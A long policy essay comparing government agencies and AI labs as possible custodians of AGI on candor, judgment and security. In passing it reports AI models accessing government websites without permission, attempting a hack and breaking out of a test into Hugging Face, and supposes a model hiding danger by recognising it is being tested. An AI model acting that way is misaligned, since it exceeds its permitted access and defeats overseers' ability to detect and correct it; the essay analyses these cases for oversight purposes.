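The day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and data from the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways. It said the models had reached only public information there and changed nothing. The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on a Department of Education website and failed, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites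 in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, though it couldn't attribute all of it to OpenAI.

Some of the evidence Transluce gave OpenAI came from publicly available web data, which suggests that OpenAI's own review was incomplete even after two months of attention to the problem. This does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything. OpenAI has not said publicly when it first learned of each incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was unaware or knew and said nothing.

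Someone inside OpenAI may have known enough to prevent the hacks. The New York Times reported on September 29 that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began to hack other organizations (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, OpenAI's leaders were unaware of some things because they didn't listen to those warnings.

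Anthropic has a clearer case of ignorance. In August 2026 it disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had an unnoticed gap for eleven months. The gap affected its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Volunteering this counts in favor of Anthropic's candor, but anything it had said about the filter during those eleven months would have been unreliable, however sincere.

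### METR's access to Anthropic

The disclosure about the classifier was part of a 186-page report on the risks of Anthropic's models. In the same report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

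Anthropic let in staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, two days before publishing the report. They stayed for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and hiring. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

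The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. In their main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

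Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the AI race more dangerous, but it is also convenient, because the same information is commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the safety policy, acknowledged both the commercial value and the difficulty the redactions create for anyone checking METR's work. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

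METR revisited the August report in a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

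METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic had recently told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said it had met it, based on the progress it expected from future models.

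Anthropic knew that the figure might well be above the level that mattered most but withheld that from the public version. The August sentence was still not clearly false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. The strongest evidence of understatement is the difference between Anthropic's two versions, because METR's October estimate can't show what was true in August.

An earlier lapse also made Anthropic's position look stronger than it was. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate. The error was minor, and two lapses are too few to establish a pattern.

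Even so, Anthropic's decision to admit METR is stronger evidence about its candor than the understatement is. Nobody outside would have known about the private wording if Anthropic had not shown it to METR. The terms also gave METR the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on it. These terms were better than those for an October review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. The case for Anthropic is stronger because it did not choose an evaluator likely to flatter it, as METR's criticism of both its risk reports shows.

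### The cases side by side

| Case | Main failure | When the organization knew | When the overseer learned | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records | False statements, blamed on ignorance | Disputed; the list worked this way from 2006 | January 2009 | Justice Department lawyers; Snowden's leaks led to publication |
| Clapper's answer | False statement | Before the hearing, although he says he forgot | Committee already knew; Clapper corrected the answer in June 2013 | Snowden, through newspapers |
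| CIA search | False public denial | January 2014 | January 15, 2014 | Feinstein publicly; the CIA's inspector general confirmed it |
| Signal chat | Misleading statement | March 2025 | March 2025 | The editor of The Atlantic |
| OpenAI's board | Withholding, and reportedly a false statement | At various times before November 2023 | Piecemeal, up to November 2023 | Directors and executives |
| Medicare breach | Ignorance, then withholding | Mid-August 2026 | September 10, 2026 | OpenAI; Albanese told the public |
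| Federal websites | At least partly ignorance | Not public | By September 25, 2026 | OpenAI, and Transluce for some of it |
| Anthropic's filter | Ignorance | Not public; after about eleven months | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research speed | Withholding | By August 2026 | METR during its visit; the public on November 5 | METR, with Anthropic's permission |

The agency cases more often involve false statements, while the lab cases more often involve ignorance and delay. This may be partly because agency heads have to answer senators' hostile questions in person and on the record, while labs mostly choose what to write and when, and so have fewer occasions to lie. The sample is also small, and it is biased because it includes only the cases that became public.

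The public found out faster about the labs than about the agencies. One of the two NSA rulings stayed secret for about four and a half years and the other for just under two, while the Medicare breach became public after 98 days. But an agency's overseers may hear long before the public does. Brennan told the committee's leaders about the search of Senate files within days, much faster than OpenAI told Australia about the breach.

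### Overseers who can look and overseers who can talk

The intelligence committees can enforce their right to be kept informed by demanding documents and calling witnesses. Knowingly making a false statement to Congress can lead to five years in prison. The surveillance court's rules also require the government to correct any misstatement promptly. No lab faces comparable formal oversight.

But these overseers usually work in secret, so they have trouble using what they learn. Wyden knew that Clapper's answer was false but could only hint at it. Few committee staff can discuss the details with outside experts, and voters can't punish a failure they never hear about. Some overseers can also lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines secret surveillance programs and publishes some of its findings.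 That left the board with too few members to take official action.

The law requires less of the labs. California's safety framework law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

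European law goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, including for giving the Commission misleading information.

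None of these laws would clearly have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach sooner. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a model that reads health statistics without permission causes none of these. The European rules also focus on serious harm. This focus is reasonable for a regulator that doesn't want thousands of trivial reports, but an AGI beginning to escape control might first be noticed through this kind of harmless intrusion.

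The White House's response to the incidents of 2026 relies mainly on the companies' own boards. On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have all of them report to an independent committee of its board.

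An auditor may find problems that the company's own staff have missed, but auditing does much less to stop the company from withholding them from overseers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so directors could keep an auditor's bad findings to themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start", according to Basu.

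OpenAI's experience in 2023 is a warning about relying on directors. The board concluded that it was not getting the truth and used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week. Overseers may also leave their powers unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* examined that report.

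Labs face more scrutiny from the public than from regulators. Journalists, researchers, competitors and customers all study their products, and employees can take concerns to the press, although OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make some of them hesitate. A lab's mistakes can also leave traces on other people's computers, which is how Transluce could check OpenAI's account without asking permission. Labs therefore have a selfish reason to disclose problems before someone else does. Outside scrutiny works much less well for internal research. Outsiders knew little about Anthropic's speed-up until METR went in, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

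On balance, the labs have been slightly more candid than the agencies, mainly because of Anthropic, which gave an outside critic access that no law required and let the critic say what the public could not see. OpenAI disclosed many of its models' incidents itself, but its delays and its former board's complaints make it hard to rank above the agencies. The agencies have a better system for forcing disclosure, and the phone records case shows that it sometimes works.

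Much of the labs' advantage could disappear once a lab held AGI. If the lab kept the system for internal use, or ran it in a classified facility, the system would have no customers to notice odd behavior and might leave no traces on the open web. The lab would be about as hidden as an agency, but it wouldn't have the agency's legal duty to keep Congress informed.

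## Who judges unprecedented risks better?

A candid custodian can still show poor judgment, either by forecasting the danger badly or by making a bad decision based on a good forecast. Suppose a custodian accurately estimates that a new model has a 5 percent chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe. Releasing the model to win a contract would still be bad judgment.

Researchers know much more about forecasting than about deciding, because forecasts are easier to score.

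### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Imagine three people who forecast the same 10 events, five of which happen:

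| Forecaster | Probability given to events 1–5 (four happen) | Probability given to events 6–10 (one happens) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Skilled | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Eight of the skilled forecaster's probabilities are off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 each, and two are off by 0.8, which adds 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, or 0.16 per forecast.

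Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, but this doesn't help anyone who needs to know which half. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. An overconfident forecaster may separate the events as well as a skilled one, but claims more certainty than the results support. A custodian of AGI needs discrimination to pick out the dangerous models, and calibration so that overseers know how seriously to take a "1 percent" risk.

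### Intelligence analysts on ordinary questions

The best measurements of an agency's accuracy come from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for these forecasts in internal versions of their reports. In one forecast, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

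The analysts' Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. In 94 percent of forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are careful because they have to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers. The main results exclude forecasts too vague to be assigned a probability, but counting those as fifty-fifty guesses raised the score only to 0.097.

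Tetlock and Mellers (2014) reply in *Judging political judgment* that many of the questions may have been easy. More than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, and 96 percent concerned events less than a year away. The raters also knew the outcomes when they judged how difficult each question was, and many things look obvious in hindsight. A follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the analysts' skill. But neither study tested the analysts on anything like the arrival of AGI.

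American evidence comes from a prediction market that US intelligence opened on its classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade bets on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. US intelligence also paid for a forecasting tournament. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project led by Tetlock and Mellers, recruited members of the public, trained them and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

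On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the classified market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, points out that the project combined its forecasts with a better formula than the market did. This complicates the popular account of amateurs beating analysts who could read secrets. When the amateurs used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. No one directly tested superforecasters against the analysts' market.

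It is also unclear whether the classified market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The reports use words like "likely" rather than percentages, so researchers had to ask readers what probability each report implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) argues that the readers' answers closely tracked their own opinions. The readers' personal forecasts, made after seeing the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market.

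Accuracy on routine questions may soon matter less in choosing a custodian, because agencies and labs can both get it from AI. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a summer 2026 tournament, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Custodians face such questions all the time, such as how much releasing a model would raise the risk of an attack.

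### The Iraq estimate

In a joint estimate in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and had resumed making chemical ones. The United States invaded five months later. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, says these judgments "were all wrong".

The commission found it reasonable for the agencies to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, but faulted them for later treating that suspicion as a presumption. Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq bought aluminum tubes, most agencies concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had already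 declared, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

Almost all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. People inside the agencies seriously doubted Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations. Nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from the speech.

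An earlier mistake in the opposite direction made this one more likely. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered it had been much closer than almost anyone expected, and the surprise influenced their estimates for years. Tetlock and Mellers warn that an agency criticized for one error tends to learn only to avoid repeating it, so after missing a threat it becomes quicker to raise the alarm without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

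People still disagree about how much politics contributed. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had said that the change from earlier estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The political scientist Robert Jervis and the writer Thomas Powers debated the question in The New York Review of Books in 2010. Jervis pointed out that the CIA had refused to endorse the White House's claims of a link between Iraq and terrorism, so it was evidently able to resist pressure. He added that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions. Powers disputed the second point, noting that Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball, and thought it no coincidence that every error supported a war the president wanted.

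Jervis better explains how the errors began, since analysts made most of the judgments before the pressure started. Powers is more convincing about the last months, when even Jervis thinks analysts saw war coming and avoided obstructing it. Neither explanation is reassuring about an agency as custodian of AGI, because honest errors could happen again without any pressure, and if the errors were political, the agency would still answer to a president.

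Even apart from the difference in country, the Canadian results don't contradict the Iraq failure, because a rare mistake barely changes an average. The Brier score also gives a missed catastrophe no more weight than a missed election result. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about forecasters who were wrong only once "and missed World War III". If the Canadian analysts had also given a 90 percent chance to one weapons program that did not exist, their score would have risen only from 0.0740 to 0.0745.

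Analysts can also learn from ordinary questions because most resolve within months. The question of whether Iraq was hiding weapons stayed open for more than a decade. The answers to its many parts depended on a single presumption, so when that presumption was wrong, many of the answers were wrong too. Political leaders also cared far more about the answer than they would about a routine forecast.

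Questions about AGI would have most of these features. A custodian might even have a similar problem with concealment, because a model that passes its safety tests may be safe or may have recognized that it was being tested. Someone convinced that the model is dangerous, or that it is safe, could explain away any result that suggested otherwise, as the analysts explained away the rockets.

### Who saw AI coming?

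The most useful comparison for AI itself is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scores about 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

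Some of the misses were large:

- Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
- In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open math problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

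Todd's own early forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, partly because it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. They often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent predictions, gives a less flattering record of the company leaders. Of the five predictions it had settled by August, it counted four as misses, including Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This conflicts with Todd's assessment less than it appears to, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd considers it a little too optimistic.

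Company leaders also had advantages that have little to do with judgment. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they are partly forecasting their own plans. People who always predict rapid progress will look like good forecasters when progress is rapid. The eighteen months of results mostly follow one trend, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are questions.

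No agency has published a comparable set of AI forecasts. Superforecasters are the nearest substitute, since US intelligence paid for the research that identified them, but they are not intelligence analysts. The superforecasters' poor results fit the possibility, rated at 40 percent in the consultancy's 2022 review, that technical expertise matters more in fields like machine learning than in general forecasting. The labs therefore have a modest advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do.

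### Why forecasting capability isn't forecasting danger

A model's danger depends on what it can do, whether people try to misuse it, whether the safeguards stop them and whether the model itself behaves as intended. A lab could predict perfectly when its models will be able to design a dangerous virus and still badly misjudge how many people would want one.

Forecasters also get more practice predicting AI capabilities than AI catastrophes. Benchmarks produce many scorable results every year and often follow smooth trends, while there is no series of AI catastrophes to draw a trend from. OpenAI, for example, was testing its models because it expected them to be good at hacking, but it did not foresee that they would leave the test and break into Hugging Face.

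In two better-documented cases, scientists on government nuclear projects estimated dangers that nobody had faced before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Heat from the fusion could cause more fusion and eventually burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly wanted all work to stop if there was even the slightest chance of this happening, according to HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019).

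A fire in the air can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it. The scientists' wartime calculations indicated that this could not happen, and Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The margin became uncomfortably thin at extreme temperatures, but those would have required bombs far larger than any then planned. Teller and his colleagues also admitted that their argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

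The scientists' forecast was right and well founded. They needed to know only that the losses would exceed the gains over the whole range of conditions, not exactly how a bomb would behave. They also took an absurd-sounding danger seriously enough to calculate it. Their decision to accept the risk was less impressive, because the people checking it also wanted to build the bomb, and nobody outside the secret project could question the level of risk they accepted on behalf of everyone else.

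The second case is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, the more common of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion. The blast also spread far more radioactive fallout than scientists had predicted, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, says fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours and calls Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilian populations.

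*Operation Castle*, a page on a nuclear history website, notes that another bomb tested in the same series as Bravo that spring also exploded with more than twice its predicted yield, while one called Koon fell far short. The designers' estimates could therefore be far too low or far too high, and their safety plans did not allow enough for this uncertainty.

The scientists who studied the atmosphere and those who designed Bravo worked at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, and both groups relied on calculation, but the Bravo designers left out a reaction that mattered. The chance that a calculation has missed something can be much larger than the calculated risk. Suppose a lab calculates that a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the flaw alone adds a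 risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. More precise arithmetic would not reduce this added risk, but independent reviewers might reduce it by looking for what the calculation left out.

### What each side gains from a wrong estimate

Commercial competition gives a lab a motive to believe its next model is safe enough. If it waits six months while a rival releases something similar, it loses customers and staff, and the public may be no safer. Many employees own shares whose value depends on the release. People who find the risk unacceptable tend to leave or never join, so those who remain may worry less than outsiders with the same evidence.

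Competition can do harm even when every lab is honest. Suppose five labs each make a reasonable but imperfect estimate of how dangerous the same kind of model is. The lab with the lowest estimate will probably release first, so the public's exposure to risk depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average one. A single government project would avoid this problem, but it would have no rivals whose different estimates might reveal a mistake.

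Belief in the product can distort estimates in either direction. It leads executives to predict that great capabilities will arrive early, which helps attract investors, and some of the same executives sincerely warn of great dangers. But a lab has an incentive to estimate low when a high figure would trigger its own safety rules. METR found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, which is consistent with that incentive but does not prove it was the motive.

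Agencies have more reason to exaggerate foreign threats. Missing an attack can end a career, while a false alarm usually does less damage, as Tetlock and Mellers observe. A larger threat can also justify a larger budget. Scholars of international relations call this exaggeration "threat inflation", and Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applies the term to the selling of the Iraq war.

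Agencies' habit of raising the alarm may not make them better custodians of AGI, because they mostly warn about adversaries. An exaggerated estimate of China's progress would be an argument for deploying an American system sooner. An agency could then overestimate the danger from abroad and underestimate the danger from its own system. Rivalry with China could push an agency to hurry in much the same way as rivalry with OpenAI pushes Anthropic.

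Agencies also need their readers' approval. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark*, a 2011 essay from the foreign policy think tank FPRI, argues that even a perfect intelligence estimate is useless without a receptive reader, so agencies have to cultivate good relations with policymakers. If an agency held an AGI that wasn't ready, it would have to say so to a president who wanted to use it. A lab's safety team has a similar problem with its chief executive, but its members can more easily resign and speak publicly because less of what they know is classified.

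### What they did with their forecasts

The history of the intelligence community's prediction market is the closest thing to systematic evidence about agencies' decisions. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it, but one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it. Its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why.

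Sixty percent of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles. No office was responsible for putting the tool to use, and one interviewee thought middle managers feared it because it "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Fifty-six percent cited a lack of interest, mainly among decision-makers. One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 percent. That is sometimes true, but a custodian deciding whether to release a dangerous model would need to consider much smaller differences.

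The interviewees all knew about the forecasting tools, so they are not typical of intelligence staff. They could also be wrong about why agencies made little use of the tools, but the low use itself is harder to dispute. Agencies paid for a way to improve their forecasts and track their accuracy, then mostly ignored it.

Even a good forecast can fail to reach the person deciding. In 1961 military planners gave the CIA's plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs roughly a 30 percent chance of working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report meant the chances were not too good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. The invasion failed within three days.

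The evidence on labs is limited to scattered cases. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of what it could do to software. That looks like a sensible response to a forecast, though the government was also taking an interest. OpenAI did too little about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and its executives had reportedly dismissed earlier safety warnings. If so, its failure resembled the one before Powell's speech, because people inside the organization had the right doubts but the organization did not act on them.

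The labs' safety policies could eventually provide better evidence, because in them a company states in advance what it will do when a model reaches a certain level. Anthropic says it has now met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so an outsider could compare its next decisions with what it promised in its policy. Because a company can rewrite its policy before a model reaches the threshold, a fair comparison would use both the old and new versions.

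The labs are better at forecasting AI's capabilities (moderate confidence), mainly because they know the technology best. An agency that hired their researchers would gain much of that knowledge. Estimating danger and acting on the estimate matter more than predicting the next benchmark score, and neither side has a good enough record on them to put it ahead. Overall, the evidence does not favor either custodian's judgment.

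## Can the four be combined into one verdict?

In the records compared so far, agencies are better at protecting model weights from theft, labs have been slightly more restrained and candid, and neither has a clear lead on judgment. Ranking the two overall requires an aggregation rule, which combines several scores into one. Reasonable rules can produce opposite rankings from the same scores, so the choice of rule needs as much justification as the scores do.

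### Dominance

Nobody needs a rule for combining the four qualities if one custodian dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. A lab that matched the agencies on security and judgment and beat them on restraint and candor would dominate them. People could then agree to prefer that lab even if they disagreed completely about how much each quality matters.

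On current evidence, government agencies and AI labs each do better than the other on at least one of the four qualities. That doesn't make them equally good custodians. Which one ranks higher depends on how much of one quality is worth giving up to get more of another, and comparing their records can't answer that question.

### A worked example

These are invented scores out of 10. They exaggerate some of the gaps to keep the arithmetic simple.

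| Quality | Agency | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Security competence | 8 | 4 |
| Restraint | 3 | 6 |
| Candor | 3 | 5 |
| Judgment | 5 | 6 |

With equal weights the lab wins, averaging 5.25 to the agency's 4.75. Someone who worries mainly about theft might want security to count for more. Call its share of the total weight *w*, and split the rest equally among the other three qualities, on which the agency has 11 points in all and the lab has 17:

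agency = 8*w* + 11(1 − *w*)/3

lab = 4*w* + 17(1 − *w*)/3

The agency scores higher when 4*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), which happens when security carries more than one third of the weight. Equal weights give security only a quarter, so the lab scores higher. A person who raised security's weight from 30 to 40 percent would switch from the lab to the agency.

Several other rules are just as easy to apply:

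| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Judge each custodian by its lowest score | Lab, 4 to 3 |
| Count the qualities each one wins | Lab, 3 to 1 |
| Compare security first and use the rest only to break ties | Agency |
| Require at least 6 on security and 4 on restraint | Neither qualifies |

The minimum rule, which uses only the lowest score, suits someone who thinks a custodian is as dangerous as its worst failing. The last rule sets floors. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British officials, describes using absolute minimums to eliminate options before scoring the rest. Here the floors eliminate both custodians, which is sensible if neither is fit to hold AGI but doesn't help anyone who has to pick one.

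Unlike a floor, an average lets a strength make up for any failing. A custodian scoring 10 on security, 0 on restraint and 8 on each of the others would average 6.5 and beat both the agency and the lab. The average always counts security as a benefit, but here it would make the lack of restraint more dangerous, because abuses would be harder to expose. The public learned about COINTELPRO after burglars took files from an FBI office, and about the NSA's phone records program because Snowden could copy documents.

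Equal weights are also not fully neutral, because they assume that a point means the same thing on every scale. Suppose a second scorer, using the same evidence, gives the agency 9 on security and the lab 2. The agency now wins 20 to 19 with equal weights. Neither scorer has made an obvious mistake, because nobody has worked out how many points of candor one of RAND's security levels is worth.

### Belfield's seven criteria

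Belfield has published a comparison of this kind, covering three possible projects to build advanced AI: a private one, a national one, and an allied one in which the United States works with companies and friendly governments. Its table ranks the three from best to worst on each criterion.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
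| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

A safe project, in Belfield's sense, does not deploy a system until rigorous tests have shown that it won't cause a catastrophic accident. A non-adversarial project avoids races that tempt people to cut corners, and a peaceful one does not provoke other states into conflict. A feasible project has a reasonable chance of happening.

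Belfield does not add up the ranks. Adding them, with 1 for a first place, 2 for a second and 3 for a third, gives a tie at 16 between the private and national projects, with the allied project well ahead at 10. The private project ranks above the national one on four criteria and below it on three.

These totals mean very little, because ranks show which project came first but not by how much. The national project might be far more secure than the private one and only slightly less peaceful, or slightly more secure and far less peaceful, and the ranks would be the same.

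The tie also depends on including a third option. The national project beats the private one by two places on security only because the allied project ranks between them. Without the allied project, each criterion has only a first and a second place, and the private project wins 10 to 11, even though neither project has changed.

Dividing the criteria differently can change which project wins. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" overlap, since both concern relations with rivals, and the three projects rank the same way on each. If the original table counted them as one criterion, the national project would beat the private one, 13 to 14 (lower is better).

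The table has no row for candor, so a project that misled its overseers would score no lower unless the deception also made it less safe or less legitimate. Of the seven criteria, security, safety and resistance to misuse come closest to security competence, judgment and restraint, respectively. The national project leads on security and safety, and the private project leads on resistance to misuse. If a candor row gave the private project a slight lead, each project would lead on two of the four.

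Even the allied project doesn't dominate the others, since it ranks last on feasibility. Leaving feasibility aside, it dominates the private project but still ranks below the national one on security. Belfield notes that people working on AI governance don't agree on which kind of project would do best, and presents the comparison as a contribution to that debate rather than an answer.

### One project or several?

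Another way to reach a verdict is to work out what would change under each arrangement. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if all Western AGI development took place in a single project. They expect such a project to be closely tied to the US government, and they compare it with several companies under some regulation. This differs slightly from choosing between an agency and a lab, because a single project could include companies. They focus on racing, the concentration of power, and information security.

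A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit might be modest. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation could slow competing companies. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

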